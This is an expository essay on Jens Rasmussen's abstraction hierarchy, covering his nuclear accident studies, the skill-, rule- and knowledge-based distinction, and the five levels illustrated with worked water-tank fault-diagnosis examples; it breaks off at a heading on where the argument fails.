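# Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy as a model of deep system understanding

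## What problem was the abstraction hierarchy meant to solve?

The abstraction hierarchy describes what a person can know about an engineered system at five levels, from the system's purpose down to its physical parts. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1926–2018) developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s while studying how operators of nuclear reactors and other industrial plants cope when something goes wrong. It has since become a standard tool in cognitive engineering, the field of designing machines and their displays to fit the way people think.

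Rasmussen graduated as an electronic engineer in 1950, worked at a radio laboratory for some years, and joined the Danish Atomic Energy Commission in 1956. He later headed the electronics department of its research establishment at Risø. Much of the department's work concerned reactor instruments and their failures, and Rasmussen's papers from 1962 cover topics such as how much a duplicate measuring channel improves reactor safety. Engineers at the time treated reliability as a purely technical matter. According to Kant (2016), in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, Rasmussen departed from this view by counting the operator as one of the components. In 1976 he and a colleague called the human element "the imp of the system", because nobody can predict what an inventive person will do in an unfamiliar emergency.

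The main steps towards the hierarchy were a 1968 report on plant reliability, a 1969 review of accidents, a 1976 model of the operator, a 1979 report on mental models and a 1983 article that combined this work. A book followed in 1986.

### What automation leaves to people

In *On the reliability of process plants and instrumentation systems*, Rasmussen (1968) gave a reason for keeping the human operator that depends on how automatic protection works.

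In normal operation, a feedback loop controls the plant. A person or a controller measures the output, compares it with the target, and makes a correction. If the correction is slightly off, the next measurement shows it. An operator working in such a loop learns from the results and soon has little need of the designer's instructions. Protection against rare failures has no such loop. A safety system monitors a few quantities and acts when one crosses a limit, usually by stopping the plant, and it cannot adjust the action by trial and correction or reverse it.

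Designers can trust an emergency stop because the test that triggers it is simple. But stopping a plant is expensive, so for lesser faults they want a milder response suited to the fault. To automate that, they would have to classify the possible failures in advance, along with their consequences and the pattern of readings each would produce. Rasmussen thought designers could not do this for a complicated plant. Kant adds that even when designers can imagine a very rare fault, the equipment to deal with it may cost more than it is worth. So the machine handles normal running and a few well-defined dangers, and the operator handles everything else, including states no one anticipated.

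Written procedures are no use for failures that the designer did not foresee, but the designer can give the operator a thorough understanding of the plant. Rasmussen considered this understanding the operator's "decisive advantage", because someone who understands how a plant works can generate information about a failure beyond what was supplied beforehand. Human operators also have drawbacks. They are slow, can take in only so much, and rely on everyday experience, so they may mistake one complicated failure for several trivial ones that happen to coincide, most often broken instruments. Rasmussen also worried that a computer that pointed the operator to the most probable cause would dull the alertness and inventiveness for which the plant employed a person.

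The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later described the difficulty more sharply in "Ironies of Automation". Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to replace the operator with automation, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

### The 1969 accident review

To see how plants actually failed, Rasmussen (1969) turned to published accident reports in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*. The paper covers 29 nuclear cases from the "Current Events" pages of the journal *Nuclear Safety* between 1959 and 1965, all with major consequences for the plant or its staff. Fifteen happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants treating radioactive or fissile material, and five in hot cells, the shielded chambers in which people handle radioactive material from outside. Rasmussen was less interested in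 who had caused the initial fault than in why the operator had then failed to correct it.

Most of the 29 accidents began during non-routine work such as a first start-up, an experiment or maintenance. Only about five arose in established routine operations, and technical failures started all of those. Human action set off roughly three quarters of the accidents, but simple slips, like turning the wrong switch, mattered in only three, presumably because designers had expected slips and guarded against them. Very few accidents involved physical processes too fast for anyone to intervene. Rasmussen judged that in nearly all the accidents, the operators could have made and carried out an appropriate decision if they had known the actual state of the plant.

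The later work builds on that last finding. The operators mostly had the means to act and knew enough to choose an action, but they misunderstood or did not know what the plant was doing.

Accidents differed by type of plant. In chemical plants, people doing an unfamiliar job lost track of the condition of valves, tubes and vessels, and this caused an accident immediately. Reactor accidents developed more slowly. A crew would finish a repair or calibration and leave the plant in an unsafe state, and the console operator would later fail to notice, either because the panel showed too little or because the operator did not believe a reading that pointed to something rare and dangerous. In about a third of all cases, especially those in hot cells, staff had not followed a prescribed procedure. Rasmussen was fairly forgiving about this. A procedure that guards against an infrequent danger is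 a nuisance on normal days, so people "improve" it, and their ability to adapt is one reason to have them there. He wanted to try giving staff better information before making the rules stricter.

Reactors often shut themselves down when someone makes a mistake, which might have kept certain kinds of error out of the record. Rasmussen therefore also reviewed hundreds of air accidents, because aircraft have no such shutdown. Simple slips played a small part there as well. Most of the failures happened when a person had to manage many variables in a complex and unusual situation, typically a landing in bad weather.

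Rasmussen acknowledged that the 29 cases were few and complex, and that he could draw only very general points from them, "according to subjective judgement". The claim that operators would have acted well had they known the plant's state is one such judgement. It concerns events that did not happen, and one reader made it from published summaries. The sample also has a gap that more cases would not have filled, because *Nuclear Safety* reported accidents. An operator who met a strange state, worked out what it was and dealt with it would not appear there, so the review cannot show how often people succeed at this or what they knew when they did.

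Risø later widened its evidence base. In *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979*, Vicente (2001) writes that the group analysed more than 645 reports of human error from the nuclear and aviation industries, as well as two field studies of professionals at work, one on electronic troubleshooting and one in a conventional power plant.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

If operators could have acted well but misread the plant, we need to explain why they misread it. In 1969 Rasmussen illustrated this kind of error with the astronomer Lalande, who was mapping the sky in 1795 when he noticed that one star had moved between two nights. Stars do not move like that, so he crossed out the first observation, put a question mark beside the second and carried on. He had seen the planet Neptune, which was not discovered until half a century later. Lalande was competent, and his inference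 was reasonable because errors of observation are much more common than new planets. But he was filling in a chart by a fixed routine, and within that routine he could only interpret an odd number as a mistake.

In *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, Rasmussen (1976) argued that the question in process plants is usually whether operators *will* do the right kind of thinking under the conditions of the job, and much less often whether they can. Operators find it hard to drop a procedure that has worked many times, even when it no longer fits the situation.

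By 1983 Rasmussen had sorted human performance into three kinds, according to what guides the action.

*Skill-based* behaviour is smooth, practised movement, such as riding a bicycle or handwriting, that runs without conscious attention once a person has decided to do something. The person usually cannot explain how they do it.

In *rule-based* behaviour, a person recognises a type of situation and applies a stored rule for what to do in it. The rule may come from experience, a colleague, a manual or earlier problem-solving. People can usually state the rule, but they follow it because it worked before and may not have the goal in mind as they do so.

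*Knowledge-based* behaviour occurs when no rule fits. The person must state the goal, think of possible plans, and test them, either by trying them out or by predicting their effects from an understanding of how the system works. Prediction requires a mental model, an internal representation of the system that the person can use for thought experiments.

The labels can mislead, because knowledge-based behavior is often a sign of inexperience. A novice has to reason through things that an expert does without thinking, and a veteran operator who runs a plant by rules still knows a great deal. The three kinds of behavior also occur together in practice. A driver steers by skill while following rules about junctions and perhaps working out a way around a closed road, and the line between skill and rule shifts with training and attention.

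### One flowmeter, three readings

People use information differently in each kind of behaviour, and Rasmussen distinguishes these uses with three terms that everyday English treats as near-synonyms. A *signal* is a quantity in space and time that a person tracks directly, with no meaning beyond that. A *sign* is a cue that triggers a rule. A *symbol* stands for a property of the system, and a person can reason with it.

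Rasmussen's 1983 example is a pipe with a valve and a flowmeter. An operator holding the flow at a set point uses the needle as a signal, watching the gap between the needle and the mark and continually nudging it towards zero.

The same needle can serve as a sign, which the operator interprets using a few rules, without thinking about water or pipes. When the valve is open, one needle position is fine and another means "adjust the flow". When the valve is closed, one position is fine and another means "recalibrate the meter".

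Now suppose the valve is closed and the needle is in the wrong place. The operator recalibrates the meter, but the needle returns to the same wrong place, and the rules don't cover what to do next. If the operator then treats the reading as information about the flow in the pipe and asks what could cause flow past a closed valve, such as a leak, the needle has become a symbol.

The instrument is the same in all three cases. Only the operator's intentions and expectations differ, so a designer cannot secure the third interpretation just by adding a better dial. The example also shows how a sensible rule can hide a fault. "Recalibrate the meter" is nearly always good advice, because meters drift. But it is also what Lalande did, and an operator who stops there will have blamed the meter for a leak. As Rasmussen defined it, a sign can be used to select or adjust an existing rule, but not to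 make a new one or to predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The valve was on top of the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. Because water was escaping through the valve, the level in the tank read high while the reactor was running short of water. The crew cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted.

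Two of the control room operators, Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, later testified to Congress. Rasmussen quoted them in 1983 from the record of the hearings, the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' *Accident at the Three Mile Island Nuclear Powerplant*. Frederick said of the high level, "I thought it was due to excess inventory", meaning too much water in the system. He explained that he had read the gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered the accidents the designers had anticipated, and that in other accidents the indications could mislead an operator. In Rasmussen's terms, Frederick had taken the reading as a sign of a different accident.

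Faust told the committee that the crew next went through several possible procedures, trying to find the one that covered what was happening. That procedure, he said, "has not been written, in fact."

The testimony fits the theory very closely, which is a reason for some caution. Both men were speaking after a disaster and had strong motives to blame the paperwork and the control panel, and Rasmussen chose the passages to illustrate a distinction he had already drawn. Frederick also complained that hardly any of the plant's measurements showed directly what was going on. A simple gauge of the water in the reactor might have helped more that morning than any amount of understanding. But designers have to think of such a gauge beforehand, so better instruments reduce the number of unforeseen states without eliminating them, and operators must still deal with those that remain.

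When the rules don't cover a fault, an operator needs knowledge that is compact enough to think with but still applies to faults nobody has described. A longer list of faults would not help, because the new fault would still be missing from it. Nor would a complete description of the plant. Rasmussen pointed out that people can attend to only a few elements of a problem at once, and a plant has many thousands.

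Rasmussen's answer was the abstraction hierarchy, which he drew partly from recordings of technicians and plant operators thinking aloud. A person should know the system at several levels, and know how each level serves the one above. Suppose a refrigerator runs all day but the milk still goes sour, and the manual doesn't list this fault. The refrigerator's purpose is to keep food fresh, which requires heat to leave the box as fast as it leaks in. Cooling removes the heat, a compressor and coils do the cooling, and the coils are at the back, pressed against the wall and covered in dust. Someone who can move up and down these levels has a fair chance of finding the fault without having read about it.

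## What are the five levels, and how are they linked?

The explanation of the sour milk used five kinds of description, and Rasmussen named each one. Keeping food fresh is the refrigerator's *functional purpose*. The balance between heat leaking in and heat leaving is its *abstract function*. Cooling is a *generalized function*. The workings of the compressor and coils are its *physical function*, and the coils' position and the dust on them are its *physical form*.

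These are the 1983 names. In the 1979 report on mental models, Rasmussen called the middle level "functional structure", but *Coping with complexity* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1981) already listed it as "generalised functions". The newer name is better because "structure" suggests how a machine's parts fit together, which the middle level deliberately leaves out.

Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990) later gave the fullest definitions in *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, where they extended the scheme from process plants to hospitals, libraries and factories. They defined each level partly by what a person needs it for.

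### Each level in turn

The bottom level is the most concrete, so it makes the easiest start.

*Physical form* covers the material, shape, location and condition of the parts. At this level, a pump in a power plant is a grey casing by the east wall with rust on one flange. People use physical form to recognise and find objects, and to answer questions such as "which of these is pump number two?" and "is it leaking?" But they seldom use it to decide what to look for. As Rasmussen and colleagues point out, someone who wants a cup wants something to drink from, and will accept almost any shape or colour. Only a person who wants one particular object, such as the jug they bought in Mannheim, searches by appearance.

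*Physical function* covers what particular components do and how they interact, in mechanical, electrical or chemical terms. In a centrifugal pump, a spinning wheel flings water outwards and keeps it moving, while a film of oil stops the metal surfaces in the bearings from touching. In a piston pump, one part slides inside another and pushes the water out. Anyone who operates or repairs equipment needs this level, because they have to know what will happen when they adjust something. An operator can reduce the flow from a centrifugal pump by partly closing the valve after it. With a piston pump, the same move mainly raises the pressure and may burst the pipe. (The 1990 report renamed this level "physical processes".)

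*Generalized function* covers standard jobs such as cooling, storage, circulation or feedback, without reference to the equipment that performs them. At this level, both pumps count as "circulation" and are described by how much water they move, against what pressure and using how much power. Typical questions are "what job does this do?" and "what else could do it?" Rasmussen and colleagues give the example of an operator who has no cooling pumps left but could still circulate water from a fire hydrant. Someone who knows the cooling system only as a set of pumps has no reason to think of the hydrant.

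*Abstract function* covers the flows and balances needed for the system to meet its purpose. Its terms are specific to neither the equipment nor the customers, so people can use them to coordinate functions that have little else in common. For example, burning coal, turning a turbine and warming a river are all transfers of energy, and the amounts have to add up. At this level a person asks where the energy goes, or whether more is coming in than going out.

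Rasmussen and colleagues applied the same idea to money and people. They noted that energy balances hold by laws of nature, while balances of money and people hold by human convention, in that "you do not kill people or burn money". They also placed priorities at this level, such as how a hospital weighs the chance of a cure against side effects. These additions take the level far beyond the mass and energy flows it described in 1981 and make it less dependable. Companies do lose money that nobody can trace, whereas energy missing from a plant's accounts must have gone somewhere.

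*Functional purpose* is what the system is for, stated as its effects on the world around it. A power plant has to supply the electricity its customers want, at a competitive price and with an acceptable return for its owners. This level also includes external limits, such as safety regulations and pollution laws. At this level, people judge whether the system is doing what they want from it, which they can't do by looking only inside the plant.

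### Why, what and how

Means-ends links connect the levels, so each level is the means to the level above. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) explain that when you treat any level as *what* you are looking at, the level above gives the reason *why* it is there, and the level below describes *how* it works.

When circulation in the power plant's cooling system is the "what", the need to remove heat from the plant is the "why" and a centrifugal pump is the "how". One level down, the pump is the "what", circulating water is the "why", and the pump's casing, wheel and bearings are the "how". "Means" and "end" therefore describe a level's relation to its neighbours, and each of the three middle levels is always both a means to the level above and an end for the level below.

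All five levels of the abstraction hierarchy describe the same system. It is an unusual kind of hierarchy because nothing at one level commands anything at another, as higher ranks command lower ones in an army, or contains it, as folders contain files.

The links between levels are rarely one-to-one and usually form a many-to-many mapping. A plant can achieve one end by several means, such as circulating water with a centrifugal pump, a piston pump or a hydrant. One means can also serve several ends. Rasmussen and colleagues mention that the owners of a power plant may use its waste heat to warm nearby homes, run greenhouses or breed salmon.

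Rasmussen and colleagues argue that people have decisions to make only because the mapping between ends and means is many-to-many. If every end had exactly one means, an operator would have nothing to choose. Instead, the operator has to look down the hierarchy for the available means, then back up for their side effects. A spare pump might circulate the water, but using it could leave another part of the plant without one, use more power, or make the room too noisy to work in.

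Rasmussen and Lind describe the design of a plant in much the same way. Ideally, a designer starts from the purpose, then chooses a production process, the equipment, and finally the components. But real equipment can always do things the designer didn't intend. For example, a tank that holds water can also overflow. So after each choice, the designer has to go back up a level to look for side effects and add controls to prevent the unwanted ones.

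Reasons come from the levels above, while causes come from the levels below. A pump ought to run at a certain speed because the plant needs cooling, but what it actually does depends on the condition of its parts. A worn bearing can stop the pump, then the circulation, and finally the supply of electricity, whereas a seized pump won't start turning because customers need electricity. A stopped pump still obeys the laws of physics, so, as Rasmussen wrote in 1983, an event counts as a fault only in relation to what somebody intended.

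### A heated reservoir, level by level

DURESS (DUal REservoir System Simulation) is a 1987 computer simulation of a small plant that heats and supplies water. Vicente used it in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (1991) to compare two displays for operators. Two streams of water, each with a pump and three valves, feed two reservoirs, and each reservoir has a heater. The operator must keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, with enough water in each to meet a demand that someone else sets. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted it to be harder than the usual laboratory task. Every control acts with a delay, and an operator can damage a reservoir by heating it while it is empty or by letting it overflow.

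A water tank can illustrate all five levels. It has a feed pump, an inlet valve, a heater and an outlet valve, and it holds 300 kg of water. The feedwater arrives at 10 °C, and a customer wants 0.5 kg of water per second at 40 °C.

The functional purpose is to deliver that flow at that temperature, without spilling or boiling the water or damaging the equipment.

The abstract function consists of two balances. Water cannot appear or vanish, so the mass M in the tank changes at the rate at which water enters minus the rate at which it leaves:

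dM/dt = inflow − outflow

The energy balance takes a little more work. Assume that the water mixes well and the tank loses no heat through its walls. Measured from 0 °C, the heat in the tank is M·c·T, where T is the temperature of the water and c is its specific heat, the energy needed to warm 1 kg by 1 °C (about 4.2 kilojoules). Incoming water brings heat in, outgoing water takes heat away, and the heater adds more:

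d(M·c·T)/dt = c·inflow·T_in − c·outflow·T + heater power

Here T_in is the temperature of the feedwater. Both M and T can change, so the left-hand side expands to M·c·dT/dt + c·T·dM/dt. Replace dM/dt with inflow − outflow, and the terms that contain the outflow cancel. This leaves an equation for the temperature:

M·c·dT/dt = c·inflow·(T_in − T) + heater power

Vicente and Rasmussen express the same physics in terms of volume and total energy.

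An operator can use these equations to work out how much power the heater needs to deliver. For the temperature to hold steady at 40 °C, the right-hand side must be zero, so the heater must supply 4.2 × 0.5 × 30, or 63 kilowatts.

Suppose the customer now asks for twice as much water. The operator opens both valves until 1 kg per second flows in and out. The mass balance still holds, so the level in the tank stays the same. But twice as much cold water is now coming in, and the heater is still at 63 kilowatts. The temperature starts falling at 3 °C a minute and eventually settles at 25 °C.

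If an operator opens only the outlet valve, the temperature stays at 40 °C, because the inflow is still 0.5 kg per second and the heater still matches it. But the tank loses half a kilogram every second, and after ten minutes it is empty with the heater still on. Someone who watched only the thermometer would have had no warning.

The generalized functions are supplying, storing, heating and delivering water. Nothing at this level requires a pump, since a cistern on a hill could also supply the water.

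Physical function describes the equipment and how it works. The pump's pressure and the opening of the inlet valve together determine the inflow, and an electric current warms the heating element. Physical form includes the size of the tank, the route of the pipes and the limescale on the element. Vicente and Rasmussen left physical form out of their main diagram of DURESS because it was so similar to physical function. It is little more than a drawing of the layout in a simulation, but many faults in a real boiler room would be visible only at this level.

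A reading can seem to describe one level when it belongs to another. In Vicente and Rasmussen's display for DURESS, a valve's position belongs to physical function, and the flow through it belongs to generalized function. The two usually go together, but a blocked valve can be fully open and have no flow.

The table below lists what each component contributes to the two balances.

| Component | Generalized function | Part in the mass balance | Part in the energy balance |
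|---|---|---|---|
| Feed pump | Supplying water | Drives the inflow | Brings in cold water |
| Inlet valve | Supplying water | Regulates the inflow | Regulates how much cold water enters |
| Tank | Storing water and heat | Holds the mass M | Holds the heat M·c·T |
| Heater | Heating | None | Adds the heater power |
| Outlet valve | Delivering water | Regulates the outflow | Lets heat out with the water; affects the temperature only by changing M |

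Only the heater affects a single balance. Every component that handles water affects both, because the water also carries the heat. This is a small example of the many-to-many mapping, and it explains why the operator who doubled the flow ended up with a lukewarm tank.

Vicente and Rasmussen asked which of these couplings a better design could remove. They considered one unavoidable because temperature depends on how much energy each kilogram of water holds, so anyone trying to reach a target temperature has to attend to both energy and mass. They attributed the shared components to the designer's choice, since the two balances could in principle have used separate equipment.

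The temperature equation supports them, with a qualification. The inflow disturbs the temperature only through the term T_in − T. If a designer heated the feedwater to 40 °C before it reached the tank, that term would be zero, and the operator could change the flow without changing the temperature. But the water would still carry heat into the tank, so the two flows would remain linked even though the two controls were separate.

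DURESS has another coupling that the single tank lacks. Either stream of water can feed either reservoir, so an operator who adjusts a valve for one reservoir may change the flow to the other. A designer could avoid this by giving each reservoir its own stream, but the operator would then have no backup when a pump failed. Vicente and Rasmussen regard the more difficult control as a tradeoff for that backup.

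The levels also differ in how easily an operator can observe them. Rasmussen and Lind pointed out that instruments can measure the flows and levels of a mass balance directly, but the energy balance has to be calculated. In the reservoir, a gauge gives the water level and a thermometer gives the temperature, but no instrument gives the stored energy, M·c·T. An operator with a traditional control panel, which has one dial for each sensor, can find it only by doing the multiplication. Rasmussen (1985), in *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management*, argued that designers therefore need an explicit description of the system at all its levels before they can plan databases and displays consistently.

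### What a person gains by moving up

Moving up the levels removes some detail, such as the make of the pump. But Rasmussen and Lind held that "information is added on higher level principles", meaning the principles by which the parts work together, so the upper levels are more than summaries of the lower ones. In man-made systems, they said, these principles come from the purpose.

The reservoir example shows that Rasmussen and Lind's claim is correct at the level of functional purpose. Even perfect data sheets for the pump, valves, tank and heater would not include the fact that the customer wants water at 40 °C. The same equipment could keep the tank at 25 °C, and someone studying the heater could not tell which temperature was right.

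The mass and energy balances are a harder case. An engineer with the data sheets and a drawing of the connections could derive both equations from physics, so in a strict sense they contain nothing new. But the engineer could also derive many other true statements about the tank, such as its weight on the floor or the noise it makes when hit. The balances matter because somebody wants a certain flow at a certain temperature. Abstract function adds a selection of the relations worth watching, which nobody could make without knowing the purpose. That selection may be the most useful information of all for a person who can keep only a few things in mind at once.

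Each level holds different information, so each lets people draw on different experience. A technician who has repaired the same model of pump in a dairy can use that knowledge here, even though a dairy has other purposes. A warehouse manager may never have seen the pump but already understands the mass balance, because stock also changes by what comes in minus what goes out. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, low-level knowledge carries over between systems built from the same parts, and high-level knowledge carries over between systems with the same purpose.

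Rasmussen and colleagues wrote that the levels depend on human conventions for describing systems, so there need not be exactly five. Other writers have since disputed where the boundaries between levels lie.

### Levels and parts

The five levels differ in the kind of description a person uses for the system. People often confuse them with part-whole decomposition, a more familiar way of organising a machine, which divides a plant into subsystems, subsystems into pieces of equipment, and equipment into components, down to the nuts and bolts. Part-whole decomposition concerns how much of the system a person considers at once, and in how much detail.

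Rasmussen and Lind treated the level of abstraction as basically independent of the division of a system into parts, and examples support this. An aerial photograph shows a whole power plant at the level of physical form. An engineer who calculates how much energy a single bearing loses to friction is examining a tiny part at the level of abstract function.

Because the two are independent, they form a grid, which later analysts call the abstraction-decomposition space. For the reservoir, part of it looks like this:

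| | Whole system | Water supply | Feed pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | The customer gets 0.5 kg per second at 40 °C | The customer never runs short of water | – |
| Abstract function | The mass and energy balances | The inflow of water and the heat it carries | Electrical energy in; moving water and waste heat out |
| Generalized function | Heating, storing and delivering water | Supplying water at a controlled rate | Moving water |
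| Physical function | How the pump, valves, tank and heater affect one another | How pump pressure and valve opening determine the flow | How the spinning wheel drives the water |
| Physical form | The layout of the boiler room | The route and width of the pipes | The casing, the mounting and the wear on the bearings |

One cell is blank because the customer has no interest in the pump itself. An analyst could fill it by treating the rest of the plant as the pump's customer, but the entry would only repeat "moving water".

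Rasmussen and Lind observed that people tend to follow the diagonal of the grid, thinking about the whole plant in terms of what it produces and about single components in terms of physics. The two dimensions are easy to confuse, probably because someone who shifts attention from the plant to a pump usually also switches from describing output to describing physics without noticing.

The confusion matters because even a complete parts list contains no reasons. It shows that the inlet valve is part of the water supply and the water supply is part of the plant, but not why the valve should be half open.

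A system can also be divided in more than one way. A map of the boiler room would group components by location, but Rasmussen and Lind preferred to group components that work together as a unit, because operators start and stop a plant unit by unit. They bring each unit into the right state, connect the units by opening valves and closing switches, and then adjust the combination until it runs steadily. With the reservoir, they would start the water supply and get some water into the tank before turning on the heater.

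## Why would an unforeseen failure call for several levels?

The five levels would be a convenient way to organise a plant manual even if nothing ever broke. Rasmussen made a stronger claim for them, which was that people who face a fault nobody foresaw have to work at more than one level to understand it. The argument has four steps:

1. A fault is a departure from what the system ought to be doing, and what it ought to be doing depends on its purpose.
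2. A physical change brings the fault about.
3. With a familiar fault, somebody has already worked out which physical change goes with which departure, and has written it down or taught it. With a new fault, nobody has.
4. The person dealing with a new fault therefore has to make the connection, which takes knowledge of the purpose, knowledge of the parts, and some idea of how the parts serve the purpose.

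### Reasons and causes

Rasmussen credited the contrast between the first two steps to the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi. In his 1954 lecture *Rules of Rightness*, Polanyi treated a machine's operating principles as a standard of correct working. They describe how the machine runs when it works properly, so they cannot explain how it breaks.

A pendulum clock works by means of a falling weight, a swinging pendulum and gears that count the swings. A bent tooth will stop the clock, and so will a dead spider caught in the gears. The principles of clockmaking don't cover spiders, so someone has to look inside to explain the stoppage. But someone who knew only the physics couldn't tell that anything was wrong, because they wouldn't know that clocks are for telling the time.

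Likewise, in Vicente and Rasmussen's simulated reservoirs, the effects of a leak spread up the hierarchy from the tank to the customer's supply, while the reason the tank shouldn't leak comes from the customer's need for that supply.

Someone who knows only one end of this chain can't trace the fault. A manager who knows only that the customer's water is lukewarm has no idea where to look for the cause. A mechanic who knows only the equipment may find limescale on the heater, a stiff valve and a damp patch on the floor, but can't tell which of them matters, because real machines have many harmless imperfections.

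Researchers who wrote diagnostic programs in the 1980s started from a similar idea. Hamscher and Davis (1987) observed in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting* that knowing how something should have worked helps in finding out why it stopped working. In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, de Kleer and Williams treated diagnosis as finding the differences between a device and a model of it. Their program predicted what the device should do, compared this with what it did, and used the mismatches to guide the search. It worked from the structure and function of the components, so it needed no list of known faults, and it didn't need anything like Rasmussen's five levels either.

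### One fault on two maps

Other programs did need more than one description. *Robust Fault Diagnosis of Physical Systems in Operation* (Abbott, 1991) described a NASA program for diagnosing aircraft engines, fuel systems and hydraulics in flight. Abbott assumed that nobody could anticipate every fault. When a turbine blade breaks off, for example, the damage depends on how many blades break and what they hit, so the same fault can produce very different readings.

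A diagram of an engine's functions shows which parts depend on which, and that is enough to trace a fault that spreads because one part no longer supplies another. But a flying blade hits whatever is nearby, including parts with no functional connection to the turbine. Abbott therefore gave the program a functional model and a separate model of how damage could spread physically, and let it combine the two in a single explanation.

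A function can also be lost while the part that performs it is intact. If an aircraft engine fails, the electrical generator it drives will stop. A mechanic who inspected the generator would find nothing wrong with it, but the crew would still have to make up for the lost power.

Davis, in *Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior*, found the same difficulty in digital circuits and explained it by adjacency, meaning which things count as neighbours. A stray blob of solder can join two neighbouring pins on a chip. This is one small change on a drawing of the board, but the two pins may be far apart on a diagram of what the circuit does, where the blob looks like two unrelated faults. Rasmussen had worried in 1968 about operators who mistake one complicated failure for several trivial ones, and here that mistake comes from using the functional diagram instead of the drawing of the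 board.

This is probably better support for Rasmussen than the philosophy is, because it shows how a person could know a system well at one level and still be baffled. But it supports using several descriptions, not his five in particular. Abbott's program also had levels of abstraction, but they differed in how precisely they described a fault. If it couldn't identify a specific fault, it identified only the failing component.

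### Why not just the top and the bottom?

A person could, in principle, repair an unforeseen failure knowing only the system's purpose, by replacing components one at a time until the system works. People repair bicycles and home computers this way, often successfully, with little idea of what the parts do.

The method breaks down when there are many parts or when a wrong move is dangerous. As Vicente and Rasmussen pointed out, the effects of an action in a large plant may be slow to appear and impossible to undo, so operators may need to work out the consequences before they act. To do that, they must know what the part contributes.

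The middle levels also shorten the search for a fault. If the temperature in one of Vicente and Rasmussen's reservoirs drifts for no obvious reason, the operator can first ask whether the amount of water has changed or only the amount of heat. If it is the heat, the operator can ask whether more is coming in or less is going out. If more is coming in, asking whether it comes from the feedwater or the heater narrows the search to one piece of equipment. Ten questions that each halve the list of possible faulty parts would reduce a thousand to one, whereas testing parts one at a time removes only one per test.

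Few real plants divide so neatly. In the reservoir, the two balances share most of their equipment, so an operator who learns that the energy balance is off can rule out very little. The more jobs each part does, the less an operator gains by reasoning down through the levels. This part of the argument is therefore about efficiency, and it is stronger for some systems than for others. It doesn't justify having exactly five levels.

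### What a new fault still breaks

Vicente and Rasmussen later strengthened the argument using constraints, the relations among a system's variables that hold while it works as designed. A new fault matches no stored rule, but it must still break a constraint to count as a fault. Designers can list the main constraints even though they can't list every fault, and an operator who knows these constraints can notice a fault that no one has described.

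Vicente and Rasmussen found three sources of constraints: the purposes of the system, the laws of nature, and the designers' choice and arrangement of equipment. The hierarchy can represent all three, and its links show how they relate to one another.

No fault literally breaks the law that mass is conserved. The operator applies the law to meter readings by assuming that the meters are accurate and that water has no other way in or out. When the readings don't add up, one of these assumptions must be false. Because such laws always hold, Vicente and Rasmussen saw them as a basis for controlling a plant in abnormal conditions, when the usual procedures no longer apply.

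Detecting an unforeseen fault doesn't always require deep understanding. An engineer could program an alarm to sound whenever the flows don't balance, and this simple rule would detect leaks of every kind, including kinds that nobody had imagined. But the alarm would sound the same way for a burst tank and a faulty meter, so the automatic response would have to suit both, which usually means stopping the plant.

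### Two missing kilograms

A larger version of the earlier water tank shows how much an operator can learn from the constraints. The tank holds 3,600 kg of water at 40 °C and is fed with water at 10 °C. The operator is refilling it while a customer draws water. The inflow meter reads 10 kg per second and the outflow meter reads 7, so the mass in the tank should be rising by 3 kg per second. The level gauge shows it rising by 1 kg per second.

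An operator who checked the dials one at a time would find nothing wrong, but 2 kg per second are unaccounted for. The tank may be leaking, the inflow meter may be reading too high, or the outflow meter may be reading too low.

The mass balance can't separate these possibilities, because all of them would explain a rise of 1 kg per second. The energy balance can help. The heater is supplying about 1,257 kilowatts, just enough to warm 10 kg of water per second from 10 °C to 40 °C (4.19 × 10 × 30).

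| Hypothesis | True inflow (kg/s) | True flow through outlet (kg/s) | Leak (kg/s) | Heating needed to stay at 40 °C | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tank leaks | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1,257 kW | Steady |
| The inflow meter reads too high | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1,006 kW | Rises |
| The outflow meter reads too low | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1,257 kW | Steady |

If only 8 kg per second are entering, the heater is supplying 251 kilowatts more than it needs to. The water will warm by 1 °C a minute at first, reach about 43.5 °C after five minutes, and approach 47.5 °C if nobody adjusts the heater. Under the other two hypotheses, the temperature will not change, because the temperature equation does not include outflow, and a leak is a form of outflow.

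Suppose the thermometer stays at 40 °C. The inflow meter is then probably fine, and the operator has to choose between a leak and a faulty outflow meter. In both cases, 9 kg per second are leaving at 40 °C, so the balances are identical and no calculation from these readings can tell the two faults apart. Somebody has to inspect the parts, by looking for water under the tank and checking the meter.

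The operator also needs to know the system's purpose to decide how urgent the problem is. If the meter is wrong, the customer is getting 9 kg per second instead of 7, which may be harmless or may flood something downstream. If the tank is leaking, the customer is getting the right amount, but hot water is escaping somewhere, perhaps near the heater's wiring.

Now suppose the temperature does rise. The inflow meter may be reading too high, or the pipe may be leaking between the meter and the tank. With a leak, the meter could correctly read 10 kg per second while only 8 reach the tank. The energy balance shows that the discrepancy arises upstream of the tank, but it again takes an inspection to tell a false reading from a leak.

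Other faults could mislead the operator completely. The level gauge might be wrong, with the tank really filling at 3 kg per second and the temperature steady. Or the inflow meter might read too high while the heater delivers only 1,006 of its supposed 1,257 kilowatts. The temperature would then hold at 40 °C, and the operator would look for a leak that didn't exist.

An operator might reasonably skip some levels. Abbott noted that diagnosing a machine in operation is meant to keep it running safely, which can require different information from repairing it. If there is a second tank, the operator could switch the customer to it without knowing the physical cause of the problem in the first. The operator would only need to know which function is in doubt and what else could perform it. So a person must connect purpose and cause to repair a plant, but not always to keep it running.

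### Where the argument fails

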